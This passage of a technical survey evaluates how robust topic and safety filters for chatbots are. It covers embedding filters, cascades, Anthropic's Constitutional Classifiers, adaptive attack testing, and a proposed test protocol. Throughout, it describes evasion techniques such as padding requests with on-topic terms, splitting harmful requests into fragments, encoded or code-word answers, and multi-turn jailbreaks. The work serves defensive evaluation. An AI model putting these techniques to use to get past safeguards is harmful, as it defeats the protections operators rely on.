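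That may be possible, since loose terms look different from full questions. But an attacker could then add a fluent sentence about export rules instead, and an honest user who types only "laser oscillators" might be refused. Rzepka and colleagues also plan to try classifiers with curved boundaries, for which the formula doesn't hold.

Better evidence for this kind of training comes from language models that serve as classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) translated their training examples, paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. Classifiers trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate.

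### Scoring a message in segments

Keyword augmentation works because one score covers the whole message. A filter could instead split the message into segments $\mathbf{q}_1,\dots,\mathbf{q}_m$, such as sentences, and let it through only if the worst one is close enough to the topic:

$$\min_k\cos(\mathbf{q}_k,\mathbf{c})\ge\theta.$$

If the sentence about the Python script scores 0.2 and the banking sentences around it score 0.9, the message now scores 0.2 instead of a score in between.

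Scoring each sentence separately also makes the filter refuse more genuine messages, because one low-scoring sentence is enough for a refusal. If 2% of the sentences in customers' messages independently score below the threshold, the filter will refuse about 10% of five-sentence messages. The true share of low-scoring sentences is probably higher, since customers say hello, apologize and describe their day. An attacker can also put the banking terms into the same sentence as the request.

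Nobody seems to have measured this for a topic filter, but related tasks give some idea of what to expect. *DataShield* (2026), which screens training data for risky passages, compared scoring each passage by its riskiest token with averaging over all its tokens. One model trained on the screened data had a harm score of 18.6 when the riskiest token was used and 31.4 when the tokens were averaged. The other models showed the same pattern.

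Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven prompt injection detectors on legal contracts, where the other party may have hidden instructions to an AI reviewer. They split every contract into chunks of about 512 tokens for nine of the detectors and into longer chunks for the other two. They counted a contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5. On 683 untouched contracts, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 92%. Some detectors flag contract language far too readily, and each additional chunk is another chance for a false alarm.

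The chunks were also too long to prevent dilution. Heimann and colleagues took hidden instructions that a detector flagged on their own and placed them in contracts that it had not flagged. When the instructions were worded like ordinary prompts, the PIGuard detector flagged 54% of the contracts and an older ProtectAI model flagged 2%. Shorter chunks reduce dilution but can cause false positives. One of Meta's detectors flagged ordinary contract text 37 percentage points more often in 64-token chunks than in 96-token chunks.

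### Combining a centroid filter with a classifier

Rzepka and colleagues also propose, but did not test, running the SVM first to remove clearly off-topic messages and then checking the rest against the centroid. A message would have to pass both filters, so the pair would refuse at least as many attacks as the better of the two. With multilingual-e5 and five added terms, the SVM refused 68% of the larger set and the centroid filter refused 9%, so the combination would refuse between 68% and 77%. The false refusal rate would likewise fall between the higher of the two filters' rates and their sum.

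Both filters use the same embedding, so a message that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. A second check based on different evidence would probably add more protection.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap check on every message and an expensive one on only some of them. Let the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per message, and let $p$ be the share of messages that go on to the expensive check. The average cost is $c_1+p\,c_2$, which is lower than running the expensive check on everything if

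$$p<1-\frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

*CT0* (2026) derives this condition for a cybersecurity model that can either give a quick score or write out an answer. The model wrote out answers for the 15% of cases that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and accuracy on the rest rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. Chua and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for off-topic prompts, with a fast embedding check followed by a cross-encoder when the result is uncertain, but they didn't test it.

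How much computation a cascade saves depends on how often its smaller model gives an uncertain result. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs an encoder of 147 million parameters with an eight-billion-parameter language model to detect unsafe content. The cascade reached an F1 of 77.4 on prompts when it sent 43% of them to the larger model and 81.1 when it sent 62%.

Two filters can also have the same overall accuracy when one accepts more of what it should reject. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a cascade that checks whether documents support the claims in a model's answer, using a cheap model that sends some claims to a leading language model. The cascade was as accurate as the language model alone at a third of the cost, but it accepted 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for the language model. That difference was not statistically significant after correction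 for multiple tests. Sending the same share of claims to the language model at random gave about the same accuracy, so using the cheap model's confidence to choose them contributed little.

If an attacker adds banking terms that raise an off-topic message's score well above the uncertain range, the first check wrongly accepts the message without passing it to the more expensive second check. The bank could send every message that looks relevant to the second check, but nearly all of its customers' messages look relevant. The cascade would then save money only on messages that are obviously off-topic.

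Cascades are more economical when the first check looks for something rare. Heimann and colleagues had a mid-sized language model screen the contracts and send only those it flagged to a larger one. This cost 6.5 times less than using the larger model on every contract, and the larger model removed all the false alarms. The cascade still missed the attacks that the mid-sized model had missed, which were about 10% of the total.

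An operator can also replace the embedding check with a language model. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which helps scientists submit protein structures to a public database, uses a small one to check whether each message is on-topic. The model's instructions list the permitted subjects, including greetings, which a strict embedding filter tends to block.

### Checking the answer

Padding a request with banking terms doesn't necessarily put them in the answer. If the chatbot responds to the padded message with a Python script, the text an output filter checks is mostly code. The attacker can also ask the model to add banking terms to its answer, but then the model has to follow that instruction too.

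An output check can't prevent the cost of unwanted work, because the model has already done most of that work, but it is more useful against harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues tested combinations of safeguards on a sample of attacks from their own trials. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model with only its safety training, 2% when a classifier also checked the input, and 0.5% when another classifier checked the output too.

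The operator also has to decide how to handle a bad answer. *Carolina Guide* (2026), a system that answers questions about university policies, corrects minor violations automatically and rejects an answer only for major ones. When it refuses a question as out of scope, it searches for related material within its scope and offers a rephrased question that the user can click.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

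The most thoroughly documented production filters of this kind are Anthropic's, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had language models generate training examples from it, then fine-tuned other language models on those examples to classify inputs and outputs. To cover a new danger, the operator edits the list and generates new examples. All the figures below are Anthropic's own.

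After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. Harmless text later in the answer can't lower a score that has already triggered the filter, which protects the classifier from the averaging that keyword augmentation exploits.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks in a test, but people had not spent thousands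 of hours attacking it as they had the prototype.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around the earlier design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text, and had the model put them back together. This would also defeat a filter that scores segments one at a time. Attackers also had the model answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The team responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, much as a cross-encoder reads a message together with the system prompt.

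The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier used a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. The cascade formula gives 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. More efficient software and newer models reduced the compute further.

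The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While the protected model reads a conversation and writes its answer, it computes a list of numbers, its activations, for each token. The probe takes these activations $\boldsymbol{\psi}_t$ from all layers and computes

$$P(\text{harmful})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi}_t+b).$$

The probe uses the same logistic regression as many embedding classifiers, but its activations come from a much larger model with access to the whole conversation, and it produces a new score at every token. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger the filter, and gave most weight to the passages that looked most harmful.

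The probe adds almost no computation because the protected model already computes the activations. If its score is high enough, a fine-tuned classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the fine-tuned classifier's than two fine-tuned classifiers' mistakes did with each other, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

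| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about four in the exchange classifier and four in the final system, so finding two and one could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the older design refused 0.073% in their own like-for-like comparison. No tester found a universal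 jailbreak for the final system, though experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a second check that uses more compute runs only if it is. This is a good use for a topic classifier because it doesn't have to judge intent, and a false alarm leads to the second check instead of a refusal.

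Topic filters could also use a model's activations. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter that uses the model's internal features to reject or reroute out-of-scope requests and needs only examples of permitted requests. But a bank that rents its language model from a supplier normally can't see the activations, so it would have to run an open model itself or depend on what the supplier offers. The classifiers in Anthropic's papers screen for weapons content, so on their own they would not protect a bank from users who want free Python scripts or try to get into customers' accounts.

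## Measuring whether a filter is robust

Anthropic paid people to try to break its classifiers. Most developers instead run their filter on a fixed list of prompts and report the share it catches. That share can be high even for a filter that fails as soon as someone tries to get past it.

### Robust against whom

Suppose a test covers $n$ things that attackers want, such as a way into another customer's account. The list has one prompt $x_i$ for each, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the filter lets $x$ through and 0 if it doesn't. The miss rate on the list is

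$$M_{\text{list}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x_i).$$

A real attacker can send other messages. Write $A_i$ for all the messages that a particular attacker could come up with for purpose $i$, given what they know about the filter and how many tries they have. One success is enough, so the miss rate against this attacker is

$$M_{A}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x\in A_i}F(x).$$

A filter is robust against the attacker if $M_A$ is low. The bank's filter might stop a customer who gives up after three tries but fail against someone who has a copy of its embedding model, so anyone who claims a filter is robust has to say which attacker they mean.

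*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences should be tested against a strong attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. It doesn't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is stricter than the bank needs for blocking requests for Python scripts, since nobody would spend that much to get a free script, but getting into someone's account could be worth the expense.

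A fixed list can also make a filter look more general than it is. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding classifier that caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts in its test. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught every prompt from two families of attack, but catching a third family, which hides a request in a harmless-looking template, required a threshold of 0.03. An operator can't know which family the next message will belong to, so they would have to apply the lower threshold to all traffic and accept more false refusals. The system's preprocessing also checks for signs of these three families, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would catch a fourth.

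### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses the same attack prompts against every defence, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and change the prompts.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a static benchmark to 96% with adaptive attacks.

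Four of the 12 were filters that check for prompt injections. An automated search that could see the filter's score and decision succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

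Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary workplace instructions. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text, the same problem the bank has with the account request.

None of the 12 defences was a cosine filter, so the percentages don't apply directly to cosine filters. But there is little reason to expect a cosine filter to do better, since an attacker with the same embedding model can compute its scores without querying it. The large number of dimensions doesn't help much by itself either. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier attacks that defeated detectors using thousands of a model's internal activations.

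Later studies show the same gap between static and adaptive results, though its size is uncertain. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that let through few static attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. But the static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that the researchers picked as vulnerable, so the selection may explain some of the gap. *WARD* (2026) reports that attacks on existing guard models succeeded much more often as the number of tries increased, so a success rate is incomplete without the number of tries.

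A failed attack is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, used an automated adaptive attack that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The study does not count this as robustness, because a better attack might have worked.

*SelfGrader* (2026) is less cautious about a similar result. An automated search for text that would make its guard model allow harmful prompts got none of them through, and the paper treats this as evidence of robustness. It may be, but a weak search would also have failed. The same doubt applies to RerouteGuard, which stopped every attacker who could see only scores.

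### Passing the filter and getting an answer

A message that passes the filter still has to get a useful answer from the model:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{passes})\times P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{passes}).$$

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both the pass rate and the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. They counted only a 5 as a success. The table gives averages over the nine attacks for filters that check the input.

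| Filter | Attacks that pass | Attacks that get a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Llama Guard blocked 30% of the attacks but reduced harmful answers by only one percentage point. Most of what it blocked, the model would have refused anyway. Prompt Guard blocked about 40% and reduced harmful answers by seven points, so the attacks it caught were more often ones that would have worked. (Three of the nine attacks adapt to the defence, so the prompts differ slightly from row to row.)

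The averages obscure how little most filters affected X-Teaming, an attack that uses several language models to plan a conversation and revise it as it goes. It succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 set-ups that Wang and colleagues tested, which included filters that check the answer.

The judge that decides what counts as harmful can also be wrong. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges are open to the same kinds of manipulation as filters, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. Judging is easier for a topic filter, since if the off-topic request was for a Python script, a tester can run the script that comes back.

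Products often have several safeguards, and adding up their separate results can mislead. Suppose two filters miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If each filter misses 10% and the misses are unrelated, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%.

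Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on an older open model, Vicuna, and found that protection depended heavily on the attack. A guard model cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A linear probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attacks.

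Testing each layer separately would also have underestimated how often the stack refused legitimate requests. Combining the layers' separate false refusal rates gave an estimate of 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. The harmless test prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

The whole system can also do better than one of its parts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that looks up stored jailbreaks similar to the incoming prompt and also analyses the prompt in other ways. Paraphrases designed to reduce the similarity got more prompts past the lookup, yet the whole system detected more of the prompts than before. The paper suggests that the rewording may have weakened patterns that the other checks depend on, although detection would probably also improve if the rewording made the prompts look stranger. The attack targeted only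 the lookup, and an attacker who optimized against the whole system might do better.

### Known jailbreaks against content filters

Xin, Chen and colleagues argued in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (December 2025) that earlier studies had overstated the threat from jailbreaks by testing models without the filters that usually surround them. They collected 417 harmful prompts in 10 categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks how to hack into a cash machine and the harmless one asks how to access one remotely.

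They applied ten published jailbreak methods to the harmful prompts, using seven language models as targets, and ran six filters on the results. Five of the filters could check both the prompt and the answer. The sixth, GradSafe, checks only prompts. The table shows how the filters did on the prompts before any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
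| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. Prompt Guard also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detections don't support this conclusion. The best evidence comes from o3, which let through at most 4% of the prompts from any attack on GPT-4o. But o3 also flagged one in seven harmless prompts and took about seven seconds per sample. Llama Guard, a more practical choice, let through between 3% and 48% of attack prompts, depending on the attack.

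Prompt Guard's results also depend heavily on the test set-up. It flagged everything here, but Wang and colleagues found that it let through 60% of attacks. It has separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and the two teams may have counted the two labels differently.

Attacks that evaded the filters often worked less well on the model. On Vicuna, the attack with the highest success rate, 98%, never got past OpenAI's moderation service. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and has the model decode it, got past that filter 81% of the time, but only 12% of its prompts produced a harmful answer.

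This trade-off may not last as models improve. On GPT-4o, CodeChameleon succeeded 71% of the time and still got past OpenAI's filter in 41% of cases, probably because GPT-4o is better at decoding. (A few of the paper's other figures for GPT-4o contradict each other, so small differences between attacks deserve little weight.)

### Fluent attacks against input-side defences

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit from August 2026, argues that many defences look for traces left by automated attacks, such as a string of odd characters at the end of a prompt. A fluent role-play scenario leaves no such trace, because the attack lies in what the text means.

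The researchers tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each of six defences assumes and how it should fail if that assumption is wrong. The study produced 13,800 records, including repeated runs with different settings. The table covers the five defences they tested on single prompts.

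| Defence | What it assumes about an attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | changing a few characters breaks it | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | deleting the end of the prompt exposes the request | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | masking words and having the model fill them in removes it | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | paraphrasing breaks it | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | it is improbable text | 11.5% |

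No defence helped much on average. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, and Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted a tenth of the prompt or half.

Pratap and colleagues also claim that defences sometimes make models less safe, which the data support less well. One model, Gemma, refused every attack without a defence but answered 5% of them with the perplexity filter. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model answer one, so chance or errors by the judge must account for the difference. The largest increase in attack success rate, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM on Phi-4, has a p-value of about 0.03, but one or two such results would be expected by chance in 30 comparisons. The clearest effect was an improvement on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate from 56% to 28%.

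The sixth defence watched conversations in which attackers split a request over four turns. It added up evidence from each turn,

$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is positive if turn $i$ looks more like an attack than like ordinary conversation, and raised an alarm once $G_i$ reached a threshold. Attackers succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations. The monitor flagged 12% of those and 15% of the rest, so an alarm was slightly more likely when the attack had failed. A running total is no help if every turn looks harmless, because it then stays near zero. Pratap and colleagues chose this way of adding up the evidence themselves, and half the conversations used a simple keyword scorer, so other monitors may do better.

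### Whether the two papers disagree

The two studies mostly measure different things. Xin and colleagues tested classifiers that judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Pratap and colleagues tested defences that mainly look for fragile or unusual wording, and they excluded output filters. Fluent text can defeat a defence that looks for such wording and still be easy for a harm classifier to recognize.

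In their audit, Pratap and colleagues counted an attack as successful if Llama Guard 3 labelled the answer harmful. Llama Guard is also one of the filters in the December comparison. An operator who had run Llama Guard 3 on the answers with the same instructions would have blocked nearly every attack that the audit counted as a success.

The results of the December comparison and the audit come closer to conflicting on attacks that take several turns. In the December comparison, Llama Guard let through only 4% of the prompts from Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. One reason for the difference is that the conversation as a whole eventually looked harmful, while the audit's monitor relied on evidence from individual turns. Crescendo may also be unusually easy to detect, since X-Teaming did well against similar filters.

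Neither study used attackers who adapted to the filter. This limits the optimistic paper more than the pessimistic one, because a filter that catches prompts copied from the internet may still miss new ones, whereas a filter that fails against copied prompts will also fail against someone who tries harder.

Pratap and colleagues suggest embeddings as one way to detect what a prompt is trying to achieve, but they did not test this approach. An embedding filter doesn't depend on odd wording, so it avoids the weakness they found, but it still captures topic better than intent.

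### A million requests a day

Suppose a product receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is hostile. Its filter catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly refuses 2% of benign ones.

| | Requests | Refused | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

Of the 20,930 refusals, 4.5% are correct. The filter refuses 21 legitimate requests for every attack it stops. To refuse no more legitimate requests than attacks, it would need a false refusal rate below 0.1%.

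Published refusal rates fall above and below that threshold. At a million requests a day, Llama Guard's 6% false-refusal rate in the December comparison would mean about 60,000 false refusals. The harmless prompts in that test were on dangerous topics, so ordinary traffic would cause fewer. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 requests a day, including any real attacks.

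The number of false refusals doesn't depend on the attackers. If they adapt so that the filter catches only 10% of their messages, it stops 100 attacks a day and still refuses 19,980 legitimate requests. A study that doesn't report a false refusal rate, such as the export-control experiment, leaves out the harm that the filter is certain to cause.

### A test protocol for an embedding filter

The tester should first write down what the attacker wants, what they know and how many tries they get, then set the filter's threshold using messages that won't appear in the test. For the bank, the test could consist mainly of groups of related messages.

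| Message | Right decision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a Python script | refuse | baseline |
| The same request with banking terms | refuse | keyword augmentation |
| The same request with as many unrelated words | refuse | effect of length |
| Genuine question with the same banking terms | answer | false refusals caused by the terms |
| Request for a way into another customer's account | refuse | intent |
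| Question about using a power of attorney | answer | false refusals on the same subject |

The test also needs a large sample of real, legitimate messages, including greetings, messages with typing errors and questions that quote an attack. If the filter refuses none of 3,000 such messages, its false refusal rate is probably below 0.1%. A few hundred messages are too few to establish a rate that low.

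The test set should include permitted and forbidden requests in each language that customers use, and some messages that mix languages. The tester should also check how the model responds to requests that pass the filter. When Wang and colleagues tested harmful prompts in Bengali, Llama Guard let 95% through, but the model gave harmful answers to only 4.4%, the same as without a filter. An operator who later switched to a model with better Bengali could lose that protection without changing the filter.

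The test should include attacks that spread a request over several turns so that no single message looks bad, and attacks that put a harmless conversation before an off-topic request. It should also include long, legitimate conversations with short replies and changes of subject, to check whether false alarms build up.

For the adaptive part, one group of testers should get the embedding model, the stored examples and the threshold, and another should see only whether the product refuses. Both groups should attack by hand and with more than one kind of automated attack. The report should give the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries. If an automated attack never succeeds, the testers should run it on a deliberately weak filter to check that the attack works. After any repair, they should design new attacks, because the old ones were designed for the old filter.

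Finally, the tester should run every attack on the whole product, with the filter on and off, and record whether the message passed the filter, whether the model answered and whether the answer helped the attacker. The model that judges the answers should not be the same one the filter uses, since it would then miss the same things, and people should check a sample of its decisions. The tester should also run legitimate messages through the whole product, because the model may still refuse a message that the filter lets through.
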